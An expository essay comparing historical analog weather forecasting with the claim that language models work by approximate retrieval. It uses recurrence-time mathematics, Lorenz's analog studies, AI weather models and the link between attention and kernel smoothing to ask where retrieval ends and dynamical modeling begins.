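# Analog Forecasting and Approximate Retrieval as Explanations of Learned Prediction

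## What it means to forecast by similarity

In analog forecasting, a forecaster searches an archive of past weather for an analog, a day that closely resembles today, and predicts that what followed then will follow now. The method needs a good archive but no physics. Weather services relied on it in the early twentieth century, before they had computers that could solve the equations of the atmosphere.

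A similar idea appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue that these models answer by inexactly recalling and blending their training text rather than by reasoning, which the critics call approximate retrieval. One could suspect the same of AI weather models, neural networks that predict a later state of the atmosphere from the present one. These models learn from decades of past weather, so they might be doing in compressed form what the forecaster with the archive did.

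Both accounts are deflationary because they explain successful prediction without assuming that the predictor has a model of how its subject works. The rival explanation is that the predictor has learned a dynamical model, which is a rule that computes the next state from the present one and applies equally to states that have never occurred.

### The analog recipe

To make an analog forecast, a forecaster describes today's weather as a list of numbers, such as the air pressure at several stations, and searches the archive for the day with the closest numbers. The search leaves out the last few days, which resemble today only because weather changes slowly. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, note that searches of real records also keep to a seasonal window, typically two months either side of the calendar date. The best match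 therefore usually comes from another year, and the forecaster uses what followed it as the forecast.

In an invented example, three stations in the west, center and east of a country report pressures of 996, 1008 and 1017 hectopascals (hPa) today, 14 January. The average at sea level is about 1013 hPa. The archive holds four January days from earlier years.

| Archived day | West | Center | East | Distance from today | Center, one day later |
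|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January, year 1 | 1021 | 1018 | 1012 | 27.4 | 1020 |
| 20 January, year 2 | 998 | 1010 | 1016 | 3.0 | 1001 |
| 3 January, year 3 | 1004 | 1003 | 1009 | 12.4 | 1006 |
| 17 January, year 4 | 993 | 1006 | 1019 | 4.1 | 995 |

The distance between two days is the ordinary geometric one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at the three stations. The nearest day is 20 January of year 2, so the forecast for the center tomorrow is 1001 hPa. A more cautious forecaster would also use 17 January of year 4, which is almost as close and gives 995 hPa. The plain average of the two outcomes is 998 hPa, and weighting each day by the inverse of its distance gives about 998.5 hPa. The gap between the two outcomes also roughly indicates the forecast's uncertainty. In Platzer and Chapron's experiments, a forecast consists of the outcomes of the 50 nearest analogs,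 all weighted equally.

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) gives the method in general form. The recorded states are x(1), x(2) and so on, up to the present state x(M). The forecaster finds an earlier time k at which the distance |x(k) − x(M)| is small, and uses x(k + T) as the forecast for T steps ahead. If the distance were exactly zero and the present state fully determined the future, the system would repeat itself and the forecast would stay right forever. Real analogs are never perfect, so the method relies on a weaker principle, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell put as "from like antecedents follow like consequents."

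That principle can fail in two ways. The small initial mismatch may grow, as it does in a chaotic system. The list of numbers may also leave out something that matters. For example, two days with identical readings at three stations can have quite different winds a few kilometers up, and then their weather will diverge. A longer archive can reduce the initial mismatch, but it doesn't add the missing measurements. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched past weather maps for close matches and raised the separate problem of how long the archive would have to be.

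### From map archives to equations

For a long time forecasters ran this search in their heads. In *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling*, Lynch describes a forecaster of a century ago who plotted the observations on a map, drew lines through points of equal pressure, and predicted the next map from experience, memory and rules of thumb. Colonel E. Gold later produced the Index of Weather Maps for the British weather service. It sorted old charts into categories so that a forecaster could quickly find several that resembled the present one.

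The index is famous because Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who had joined the same weather service in 1913, criticized it at the start of *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He first described it fairly. It spared forecasters troublesome calculation and the risk of errors in theory or arithmetic, and it used the atmosphere's past as "a full-scale working model of its present self." He then compared it with the Nautical Almanac, the annual tables from which navigators read the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Those tables were very accurate, but their accuracy could not come from finding an earlier arrangement of the heavens and copying what followed, because no arrangement ever occurs twice. Richardson therefore questioned why anyone should expect to find today's weather map in a catalog of old ones. He added that the approximate repetition clearly did not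 hold for many days, since forecasts for the British Isles at the time reached only about three days ahead.

The argument rests mainly on a comparison with astronomy. An astronomer can apply the equations to any arrangement of planets, including one that nobody has recorded. Richardson wanted to do the same for the air. The American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe had already proposed in 1901 to treat forecasting as a problem in physics, and in 1904 the Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes had divided the task into two steps: establishing the present state from observations, then using the laws of motion and heat to calculate how it changes. Richardson worked one example by hand and calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hPa in six hours at a place where it had in fact hardly changed.

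A forecaster using Gold's index could hardly have made this error, because no archive would have held such a pressure rise to copy. Calculation can produce states outside the record, including absurd ones. Lynch later reran the computation and traced the error to Richardson's starting data, in which the winds and pressures were out of balance. When Lynch smoothed the same data to restore the balance, the calculated change shrank to less than 1 hPa.

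Richardson lacked upper-air observations, stable numerical methods and, above all, computing power. By 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney had enough of all three to make four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The model treated the atmosphere as a single layer, and each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, but the predicted large-scale flow was reasonably close to what happened. Regular computer forecasting followed in 1958, and the useful range of forecasts has since grown by about a day per decade. Forecasting by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer is called numerical weather prediction.

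Historians differ on how long the older method lasted. Cecconi and colleagues say forecasters worked from remembered patterns until World War I, whereas Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, says the analog approach was central to practical forecasting until the modern era. The later date fits better with Gold's index, published in 1920.

### Training a network on a record

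AI weather models again use an archive of past weather, usually ERA5, a gridded reconstruction (reanalysis) that blends observations with a physical model. Engineers take about 40 years of it and form pairs of states, usually 6 to 24 hours apart. The network receives the earlier state and predicts the later one. A training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After many passes through the archive, the weights are final. To make a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, taking each output as its next input.

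At six-hour intervals, 40 years come to roughly 58,000 states, and consecutive ones are nearly alike. The trained model runs on its weights alone and does not search these states. But the later state in each training pair is what an analog forecaster would copy, the last column of the table above. A network could reduce its error by learning something like that table and interpolating between its rows, or by learning a rule that approximates the physics. Training favors whichever gives the smaller error, so we cannot tell from the training procedure alone which one the network learned.

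Language models have the same structure, but they predict text instead of weather. They predict one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. To produce an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The text it receives when someone uses it, including the user's question, is its context.

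Most current systems go through further training after that. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) explains the method behind DeepSeek's R1, one of the first "reasoning models," which write out a long intermediate text before answering. The model generates several attempts at a question whose answer a program can check, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more probable. This changes which continuations the model is likely to produce, but not its architecture. The record that shapes a current model therefore includes its own successful attempts as well as human writing.

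### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, made the best-known argument that such systems retrieve. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls language models "n-gram models on steroids." An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of such runs. If "the cat" came before "sat" more often than before any other word, the model predicts "sat" after "the cat." On this view, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was roughly a 3001-gram model because it predicted each token from the previous 3,000.

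Kambhampati argues that language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval." Unlike a database, which indexes its records and returns them exactly, a language model builds a continuation one word at a time, by probability, and cannot guarantee that it will reproduce even a text from its training data. He attributes both the technology's appeal and its chief defect to this mixing and matching of text, since users call the result creative when it is apt and a hallucination when it is false.

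Kambhampati's claim about retrieval concerns a model that has no search tool and can draw only on its weights. This differs from retrieval in the ordinary sense, which means looking up documents. Many chatbots can search the web or a company's files, place the passages they find in the context and answer from them, and the user can open and check the documents.

One reason to think that language models retrieve answers rather than reason is that principled reasoning often requires a laborious search through possibilities, and training on next-token prediction doesn't obviously produce one. Recall can also easily pass for reasoning. Interviewers used to ask why manhole covers are round, and the first candidates may have had to think. Once the question appeared in books of interview questions, a good answer mainly showed that the candidate had read them. A language model has in effect read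 all of these books, so a correct answer to a familiar kind of problem is weak evidence of reasoning. To test for this, Kambhampati's group disguised the names in planning puzzles, and GPT-4's success rate fell steeply.

Kambhampati still values the models as sources of ideas and candidate solutions, provided that a separate, reliable program checks the results.

Reasoning models have made the claim harder to defend. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that these models were clearly better at planning problems, but said "the jury is still out" on whether they had moved beyond approximate retrieval. They described the extra training as a way of "compiling reasoning into retrieval", in which the checking program does the reasoning and training gradually builds its verdicts into the model's first guesses. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong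 Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. By then an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics with no stored solution for it to recall. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would.

"Retrieval" could be stretched to cover any success. In 2024 Kambhampati held that a model which improved after further training on planning problems would only have turned planning into retrieval, and the 2025 account treats reinforcement learning in much the same way. If every skill that comes from training counts as retrieval, calling a skill retrieval no longer helps us predict where it will fail. The claim becomes testable if it specifies where the skill should run out, as Kambhampati and colleagues do. They predict that a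 model trained on problems of a certain size, such as multiplication with a given number of digits, should quickly lose its ability to guess well as the problems grow, and that further training should extend that limit without removing it.

### Retrieval and synthesis

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a friendlier version of the same idea. The blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" and compares them to old library card catalogs, which also connected readers with other people's work. On this account, someone who has a chatbot write a job application is drawing on the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. Shalizi had already developed the theme with Farrell, Gopnik and others in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*,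 which places the models in a line with writing, print and internet search.

The n-gram comparison doesn't explain how a language model handles contexts it has never seen. Counts work for runs of two or three words, but almost any run of 3,000 tokens is new, so a table of counts would have no continuation for it. A language model still gives a sensible one. Shalizi attributes this to smoothing, in which the model treats different-looking contexts as similar, to varying degrees, and gives them similar continuations. He identifies attention, the component that weighs the parts of a context against each other, with kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts by averaging known cases and gives more weight to those most like the new one. The weighted average of two January days above is a small example. The accounts of weather and text therefore both claim that a predictor handles a new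 case by drawing on similar known cases.

*Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) adds synthesis to the retrieval account, describing generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis." It argues that the models work by formulas, the templates and conventions that fill their training text. Much of human culture is formulaic too, from oral epics to scientific papers, and Shalizi sees nothing wrong with that. On his account, the models are mechanized tradition. Recht (2026), in *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions*, remarks that this description is not controversial. That seems right for its mild form, since few people would deny that language models draw on their training text and recombine it. The controversial part is Shalizi's flat statement, in a 2025 post, that these are not reasoning or planning systems, which makes his account no less deflationary than Kambhampati's,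 though friendlier.

### What turns on the answer

A deflationary account is compatible with the predictions being good. A forecaster with a long archive may do very well by copying when the weather is of a common type, and a dynamical model would then give nearly the same forecast. A case unlike any in the record would distinguish copying from dynamical modeling.

Suppose the three stations in the example report 962, 975 and 990 hPa today, a storm far deeper than any in the archive. The nearest archived day is 17 January of year 4, at a distance of about 53, so the recipe predicts 995 hPa for the center tomorrow. Averaging the four days cannot give a lower forecast, because 995 is the lowest next-day reading in the archive. The forecaster could instead add the analog's change to today's reading. Pressure at the center fell by 11 hPa after the analog, so the forecast would be 964 hPa. This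 method can predict values below those in the archive, but it assumes that a very deep storm develops at the same rate as an ordinary one, and the archive has no evidence for or against that. A sound dynamical model would calculate the development from the storm itself.

The same worry applies to any system fitted to a large body of data. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Shalizi published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that training for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, and that models may do badly with "anything genuinely novel." They may also give no sign that a situation is new to them. The analog forecaster can check the distance column, where a jump from 3 to 53 warns that the situation is unfamiliar.

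Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that discussing what the models can do is more productive than discussing their inner workings. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are valuable even though nobody knows which statistical associations they rely on, but she still wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust these systems. The reason matters more when nobody can check the answer before acting on it. Mathematicians can check a proof however the machine arrived at it, but people have to decide whether to evacuate before they can compare the forecast of an unprecedented storm with the weather.

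## How long a record would literal retrieval need?

The archive in the example above held four days, with three pressure readings for each. Weather services have decades of records, but they also have to match the weather over a much larger area and through the depth of the atmosphere. If a close match for today's weather almost never exists, a network that forecasts well cannot be relying on finding one. Meteorologists and physicists have worked out how long an archive would have to be, and the length depends heavily on what has to match.

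### Lorenz's search through five years

In his 1969 study of analogs, Edward Lorenz mainly wanted to measure how fast forecast errors grow. Other researchers had estimated this with simplified computer models, but a critic had objected that such estimates reflect the models more than the real atmosphere. Lorenz instead used pairs of similar days from the weather record. If two days are nearly alike, one can stand in for a slightly wrong measurement of the other, and the speed at which their weather then diverges shows how fast the error grows.

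Lorenz's record held the heights of three pressure surfaces (200, 500 and 850 millibars) at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere, twice a day for the years 1963 to 1967. The height of the 500-millibar surface, for example, is the altitude at which the air pressure falls to 500 millibars. A map of these heights shows the highs and lows and, indirectly, the large-scale winds. Lorenz measured the distance between two states as the root-mean-square height difference over the grid, and he compared only states from different years that fell within a month of the same calendar date. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis that Lorenz supervised, gives the number of pairs as over 400,000.

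Lorenz found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones." Even the most similar pair differed by more than half as much as an average pair. Differences of that size grew by nearly 10 percent a day, doubling in about eight days. Very small differences should grow faster, because two maps that already differ a great deal have little room to differ more. Lorenz assumed that a term proportional to the square of the difference slows the growth. He then extrapolated back to very small differences and obtained a doubling time of about 2.5 days.

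He also estimated that it would take 140 years of data to find a pair only half as far apart as the average. That estimate is for the best pair anywhere in the record, but a forecaster needs a match for one particular day, which is harder to find. The same difference appears in the birthday puzzle. Among 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but you would have to meet 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. Lorenz's 400,000 pairs came from about 3,650 states, so each state had only about 220 candidate matches.

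### The estimate of 10^30 years

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that an archive would have to cover about 10^30 years, roughly 10^20 times the age of the universe, to contain two flow patterns that agree to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, set out the reasoning. Suppose that D independent numbers describe the state of the atmosphere, and let α be the chance that two randomly chosen states agree closely enough in one of them. The chance that they agree in all D is α^D. The chance that an archive of L independent states holds at least one match is then 1 − (1 − α^D)^L. Van den Dool required this to be 95 percent, which gives

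L ≈ 3 / α^D.

To obtain α, he assumed that the differences between states follow a bell curve, which is reasonable when many numbers describe each state.

If α is one in ten, for instance, a state with 30 independent numbers needs an archive of 3 × 10^30 independent states, while a state with three needs only 3,000. If the weather produces an independent state about every five days, collecting those 3,000 would take roughly 40 years.

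Forecasters can therefore find good analogs for a small area, or for a large one that they describe by its two or three leading patterns. Platzer and colleagues note that forecasters now usually reduce the number of dimensions as far as possible before searching. The forecast then depends heavily on what they choose to match. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a climate.gov article about El Niño (the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific), calls that choice contested.

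Recurrence times also vary widely around their mean, and some states need a much larger archive than others. Catherine Nicolis showed this in 1998, as Platzer and colleagues recount. An archive may hold several fair matches for a common winter pattern but none for a rare storm.

### Why the wait grows with dimension

Van den Dool's result follows a more general law that doesn't assume a bell curve. In 1890 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that certain systems confined to a bounded set of states will return as close as we like to almost any starting point if we wait long enough. His theorem covered systems without friction. Cecconi and colleagues explain that it extends to systems with friction, such as the atmosphere, if the starting point lies on the attractor, the set of states that a system keeps visiting once it has settled down. A good analog will therefore turn up eventually.

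Kac's lemma, proved by the mathematician Mark Kac, gives the mean time between visits to a region of states as one divided by the probability of being in that region. If the system spends a fraction p of its time in the region, a record of M states contains about pM visits, so the average gap between them is about M/(pM), or 1/p steps.

Now let the region be all states within a distance r of today's, with r as a fraction of the attractor's size. If the attractor were a line, a tenth of its length would hold about a tenth of the states. In a square, a patch a tenth as wide would hold about a hundredth of them, and in a cube about a thousandth. In general, the probability that a state falls in the region scales as r^D, where D is the effective dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to locate a state on the attractor. The recurrence time therefore scales as 1/r^D.

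The same relation gives the distance to the best match in a record of fixed length. A record of M states holds about one match within r when M × r^D = 1, so the nearest state lies at a distance of about

r = M^(−1/D).

Forty years of six-hourly states make M about 58,000.

| Effective dimension D | Distance to the nearest of 58,000 states, as a share of the attractor's size | States needed for a match within 0.1 |
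|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 10^20 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10^100 |

With 20 dimensions and a 40-year record, the best match is 0.58 of the attractor's size away. Doubling the record to 80 years would reduce that distance only to 0.56.

Using several analogs doesn't solve the problem either. Platzer and colleagues derive that the distance to the k-th nearest analog grows as k^(1/D) in D dimensions. In three dimensions the fiftieth analog is about 3.7 times as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only 1.2 times as far. A forecaster who averages 50 analogs in a high-dimensional system is therefore combining almost equally poor matches.

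The nearest matches are farther away than the table shows, because successive states resemble each other. If only one state every five days counts as independent, the 58,000 states shrink to about 2,900, and the distance to the nearest match rises from 0.03 to 0.07 in three dimensions and from 0.58 to 0.67 in 20.

### Dimension and chaos

Cecconi and colleagues tested the scaling on Lorenz-96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a highly simplified model of the atmosphere. Each variable stands for the weather at one point on a circle of latitude. They ran two chaotic versions, one with 20 variables and one with 21. With their settings, the 21-variable version has an effective dimension of about 3.1, smaller than the 20-variable version's 6.6. They picked this unusual case to show that the number of variables in a system can be a poor guide to its effective dimension.

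A record of 100 states was enough to contain a match within 1 percent of the largest distance in the 21-variable version, but 10 million states were not enough in the 20-variable version. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) estimates that the 20-variable version needs a billion or more.

These figures also show that the simple formula can be far off. For a dimension of 3.1, it gives more than a million states, when 100 were enough. It leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the attractor, so the distances in the table above are only a rough guide for any real system. The formula is more reliable for estimating how the number of states needed grows as the match gets closer. Halving the distance to the best match takes 2^D times as many states, or about 9 times as many at a dimension of 3.1 and 97 times at 6.6.

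Chaos limits prediction in a different way. Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*, point out that a forecaster who knows the equations gains little from the system's past. What counts is an accurate measurement of the present. In a chaotic system, a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, so a forecast stays useful for

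(Lyapunov time) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

To extend a forecast by one Lyapunov time, a forecaster who uses equations must measure the present state 2.7 times more accurately, while one who uses an archive must find an analog that is 2.7 times closer. By the recurrence formula, finding that analog takes 2.7^D times as many recorded states, so the record must be about 20 times as long if D is 3 and about 500 million times as long if D is 20.

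Retrieval can fail even when a system isn't chaotic. Cecconi and colleagues give the example of a chain of oscillators that swing at unrelated frequencies. The motion is regular, but the time until they all return together grows exponentially with the number of oscillators.

By contrast, people have predicted tides from past records since the first half of the nineteenth century, even though tides are chaotic. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin fitted past water levels at a port with 10 or 20 regular cycles whose periods they knew from astronomy, and built a machine of gears and pulleys to add the cycles up. Analysts of tidal records have since found effective dimensions of only 3 to 4. Small eddies add many more dimensions, but they hardly affect the water level at the port.

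### The same count for text

We can make a similar estimate for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible runs of ten tokens. A large model's training text has about 10^13 tokens, so it can contain at most about 10^13 different runs of ten, or one in 10^34 of those possible. If all runs were equally likely, a stretch of ten tokens from a user's question would practically never appear in the training text.

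Real language is far more repetitive than that. Grammar, meaning and habit rule out almost all of the 50,000 tokens at any given point. Suppose, as a rough guess, that ten continuations are plausible at each step. Then there are 10^10 plausible runs of ten tokens, and the training text could contain each of them a thousand times. But there are 10^20 plausible runs of 20 tokens, again far more than the training text could contain.

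Redundancy therefore makes longer matches possible. Without it, a text of 10^13 tokens could cover all runs of up to about three tokens. With ten plausible continuations per step, the limit is about 13 tokens, and with three it is about 27. These limits are averages, but a famous speech or a standard software license may recur word for word over hundreds of tokens, while an unusual sentence may have no match beyond its first five. Kac's lemma would again lead us to expect this, since common states recur sooner than rare ones.

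Unlike weather, text has no obvious measure of distance. Two air pressures that differ by 1 hPa are nearly the same, but adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while replacing every noun with a synonym may barely change it. A system that retrieves by similarity needs a good measure of similarity, and we can't learn how a language model gets one by counting strings.

The count rules out a table that lists every long context with its continuation. It doesn't refute Kambhampati's account, because approximate retrieval doesn't need such a table.

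### The argument that data cannot replace models

Hosni and Vulpiani used the recurrence argument to argue that data alone could not solve even a well-defined problem such as weather forecasting. They were responding to a popular claim, made in 2008 by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, that big data was making the scientific method obsolete.

Even if Maxwell's principle holds and a system keeps behaving as it has, Kac's lemma implies that similar cases are too rare to rely on. By one estimate, once the dimension exceeds about 10, a match to within 5 percent takes so long to recur that nobody will observe one. At dimension 10, the simple formula gives a wait of 20^10 steps, or about 10^13.

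Often we don't know which variables make up the state. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows how to reconstruct the state from a long series of measurements of a single quantity. But the required length of the series also grows exponentially with the dimension, and Hosni and Vulpiani say the method fails in practice above about five or six dimensions.

Hosni and Vulpiani also argue from history that too much detail can make forecasts worse. Richardson's equations were correct, but they also described fast waves that don't matter for the weather. Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann saw that forecasting needed simpler equations without these waves, which also let the computer take longer time steps. Hosni and Vulpiani regard choosing the right level of description as something of an art that depends on theory and experience. They conclude that forecasters need a compromise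 between modeling and data.

AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of data without the equations of motion, have since tested this argument. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation, and that leading forecasting centers are putting them into service.

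The mathematics of recurrence is sound, but Hosni and Vulpiani drew too broad a conclusion from it. They wrote that without a theory, a purely inductive method can only use time series and analogs. A neural network also learns from a time series, but it doesn't need a state to recur. In 2012, Cecconi and colleagues, including Vulpiani, had stated the limit more narrowly, applying it to every method that relies on how often sequences of states occur. That includes analog forecasting and n-gram tables, but need not include a network that fits a function to the data.

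Reanalysis is produced with a physical model, which brings decades of theory into the training set. This is a good reason not to treat AI weather models as proof that science can do without theory. But it doesn't help defend literal retrieval, because global weather patterns recur no sooner in a physically consistent archive than in a raw one.

The warning about excessive detail has held up better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI models trained on less detailed data forecast the large-scale weather better, even though they behave less like the real atmosphere in other respects. Hosni and Vulpiani would have expected a theorist to choose the level of detail, but the available data and computing power largely determined it for AI weather models.

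### Why forty years were enough

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask why 40 years are enough when earlier work had called for 10^30, and they offer several reasons. One is that the training data are coarse. The states are hours apart on a grid with spacings of tens of kilometers, so they leave out most of the small, fast motions through which errors grow quickest. A network trained on such data learns a system in which large-scale errors grow more slowly than in the real atmosphere.

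Cecconi and colleagues had already shown that coarseness can also make analogs easier to find. They used a version of Lorenz-96 in which each slow, large variable is coupled to ten fast, small ones. The whole system has an effective dimension of about 10, but this falls to about 3 if the search allows mismatches larger than the fast variables. By the simple formula, a match within a tenth of the attractor's size then requires a thousand states instead of 10 billion. Errors in the slow variables also grow roughly ten times more slowly than errors in the full state, so even a mediocre match can give a useful forecast of the slow variables.

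Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because Lorenz's data were coarse too. His 1,003 points per surface and two maps a day were too sparse to resolve thunderstorms, and he still found no good analogs. Even without the small motions, a good analog has to match the highs and lows of an entire hemisphere at once.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also question the assumptions behind the old estimates, including the dimension of the attractor. Platzer and colleagues treat dimension as varying from state to state and with the closeness of the match. Because D is an exponent, revising it greatly changes the size of the archive needed. In the example with α at one in ten, lowering D from 30 to 15 cuts the archive from 3 × 10^30 states to 3 × 10^15.

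That would still be far too long. At the same tolerance, 58,000 states would be enough only if D were about 4 or lower, and Lorenz's search suggests that it is higher. If D were 4, the simple formula would give a distance of about 0.04 of the attractor's size for the closest of 400,000 pairs. Lorenz's closest pair was more than half as far apart as the average pair. Many of his pairs overlapped in time, and the formula leaves out a constant, but neither seems likely to explain so large a difference.

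The learning method probably explains more, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest it may. An analog forecast uses only the few archived states nearest to today's. A network uses the whole archive to fit one smooth function that approximates the flow map, which takes each state to the state that follows a fixed time later. Even states very different from today's can help determine this function.

As an extreme case, suppose that 20 numbers describe a system and that each number's next value is exactly a weighted sum of the 20 present values plus a constant. Then 21 sufficiently different examples determine this linear rule completely, and it holds for every state, however unfamiliar. A forecaster who looks for a match within a tenth of the attractor's size would need about 10^20 examples and would still get only an approximate answer.

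The atmosphere is not linear. If all we know about a function is that it is smooth, the amount of data needed to learn it still grows exponentially with the dimension. A network that succeeds with 40 years of data must therefore benefit from some further regularity. One candidate is that the weather at a given place six hours from now depends mainly on the current weather nearby. Another is that the same physical laws hold everywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say there is still no theory relating the amount of training data to the accuracy of AI weather models.

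Their remaining reason relies on the second of these regularities. AI weather models can learn about an event that is new to one region from similar events in other regions, which is called translocation. Each global state therefore provides many local examples, so the training set is larger than its number of dates suggests.

### Matching in pieces

Learning from other regions could also let retrieval avoid the recurrence limit. Suppose we divide the hemisphere into 30 regions and describe the weather in each with three numbers. The whole state has 90 dimensions, and the nearest of 58,000 archived states lies at a distance of about 0.89, too far to be useful. For one region alone, the nearest lies at 0.03. If all regions behaved alike, each could also use the records of the other 29. It would then have 1.74 million cases, and the nearest would lie at about 0.008.

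A forecaster could therefore assemble tomorrow's map from 30 good local analogs, each from a different day and perhaps a different place. Neighboring pieces may not fit together at the edges, however, and weather crosses the borders, so the forecaster would have to find new matches after every short time step. Regions are also not fully interchangeable, since a storm over mountains behaves differently from one over the sea. But none of these problems requires an archive of 10^30 years.

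Borrowing helps much less if the whole pattern still has to match, as Dockery found in the laboratory. He analyzed about 100 photographs of water in a rotating pan, heated at the rim and cooled at the center. The water's flow resembles the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. Because the pan is symmetrical, he could turn one photograph relative to another and compare them again, but the extra comparisons didn't produce more good analogs.

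Another way around the limit is to construct an analog from several past patterns when no single one is close enough, as Van den Dool proposed. NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* applies this method to sea-surface temperature. It describes the ocean with 20 numbers, the strengths of five leading patterns in each of four successive three-month periods. It then finds a weighted sum of past cases that comes as close as desired to the present one. A weighted sum of 20 sufficiently different cases can match any set of 20 numbers exactly. The forecaster applies the same weights to what followed each case. This works to the extent that the ocean responds linearly, so that doubling an anomaly doubles its consequences.

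The limit therefore excludes the most literal form of retrieval, where a system finds a past state that resembles the whole present state and copies what came next. It doesn't exclude matching small pieces or blending many cases, which is closer to what critics of language models have in mind. A text of 10^13 tokens is much too small to contain most pages a user might write, but it probably contains nearly every short phrase on them many times. Similarly, forty years of weather may hold a good match for today's conditions over most individual regions, although no single day in the archive resembles today over the whole globe.

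## Where retrieval ends and a dynamical model begins

A forecaster who blends many past cases has moved away from literal retrieval. Better blending brings the forecast closer to what a dynamical model would calculate, and with unlimited data the two methods can compute the same function. Retrieval and dynamical modeling are therefore two ends of a range, and a trained network may lie anywhere between them.

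### Weighting the analogs

A weighted average of past outcomes is a form of kernel smoothing, which the statisticians E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964. The forecast for the present state x is

forecast(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the archived states, yᵢ is what followed each of them, and both sums run over the whole archive. The kernel K is a function that gives a large number for similar states and a small one for dissimilar states. A common choice is K = exp(−d²/ε), where d is the distance between the states and ε controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

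For the four January days in the opening example, ε = 25 gives 20 January of year 2 a weight of 58 percent and 17 January of year 4 a weight of 42 percent. The other two days get almost no weight, and the forecast is 998.5 hPa. A tiny ε puts all the weight on the nearest day, so the forecast is a copy of that day's outcome, 1001 hPa. A huge ε weights all four days equally and gives 1005.5 hPa whatever today's weather is.

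Weighting also keeps the forecast from jumping when a small change in the observations changes which day is nearest. If the western station had reported 995 hPa instead of 996, 17 January would have been the nearest day, and the copied forecast would have jumped from 1001 to 995 hPa. The weighted forecast would have moved only from 998.5 to 997.9. Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, used weighted groups of analogs partly to avoid such jumps. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than copying, both in a simplified model of the atmosphere and in a simulation of the North Pacific. They also compared short sequences of states instead of single snapshots, which recovers some of the information that a snapshot lacks. But plain averaging flattens a forecast, because it mixes in what followed other days even when today's exact state is in the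 archive.

### The same formula in a language model

Language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, which represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Its attention component calculates three further vectors from these: a query q for the current token, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each token in the context up to that point. The output is

Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

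where d is now the length of the key vectors and q·kᵢ is the dot product, which is large when the query and key point the same way. This is the formula for kernel smoothing. The query takes the place of today's weather, the keys replace the archived states, and the values replace the outcomes. Tsai and colleagues published this identity in 2019. Shalizi, who noticed it independently in 2023, explains it in the notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023).

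Attention averages over the context, not the training data, so the identity supports the retrieval account less than it seems to. The "archive" is the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. Shalizi points out in his notes that the model doesn't keep its training text for comparison, and that its weights take up much less memory than that text would. Training does determine how the model calculates queries, keys and values. The weights may also store passages of training text, but showing this requires other evidence, because the attention formula would be the same either way.

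Attention also differs from an analog forecast because it averages value vectors computed from the matched tokens themselves, whereas the forecast averages what came next after each match in the weather archive, yᵢ. A transformer can still look up what came next by stacking layers. After one layer, a token's vector can contain information about the token before it. A later layer can then attend to a token that followed an earlier "Mount", such as "Everest", and retrieve it.

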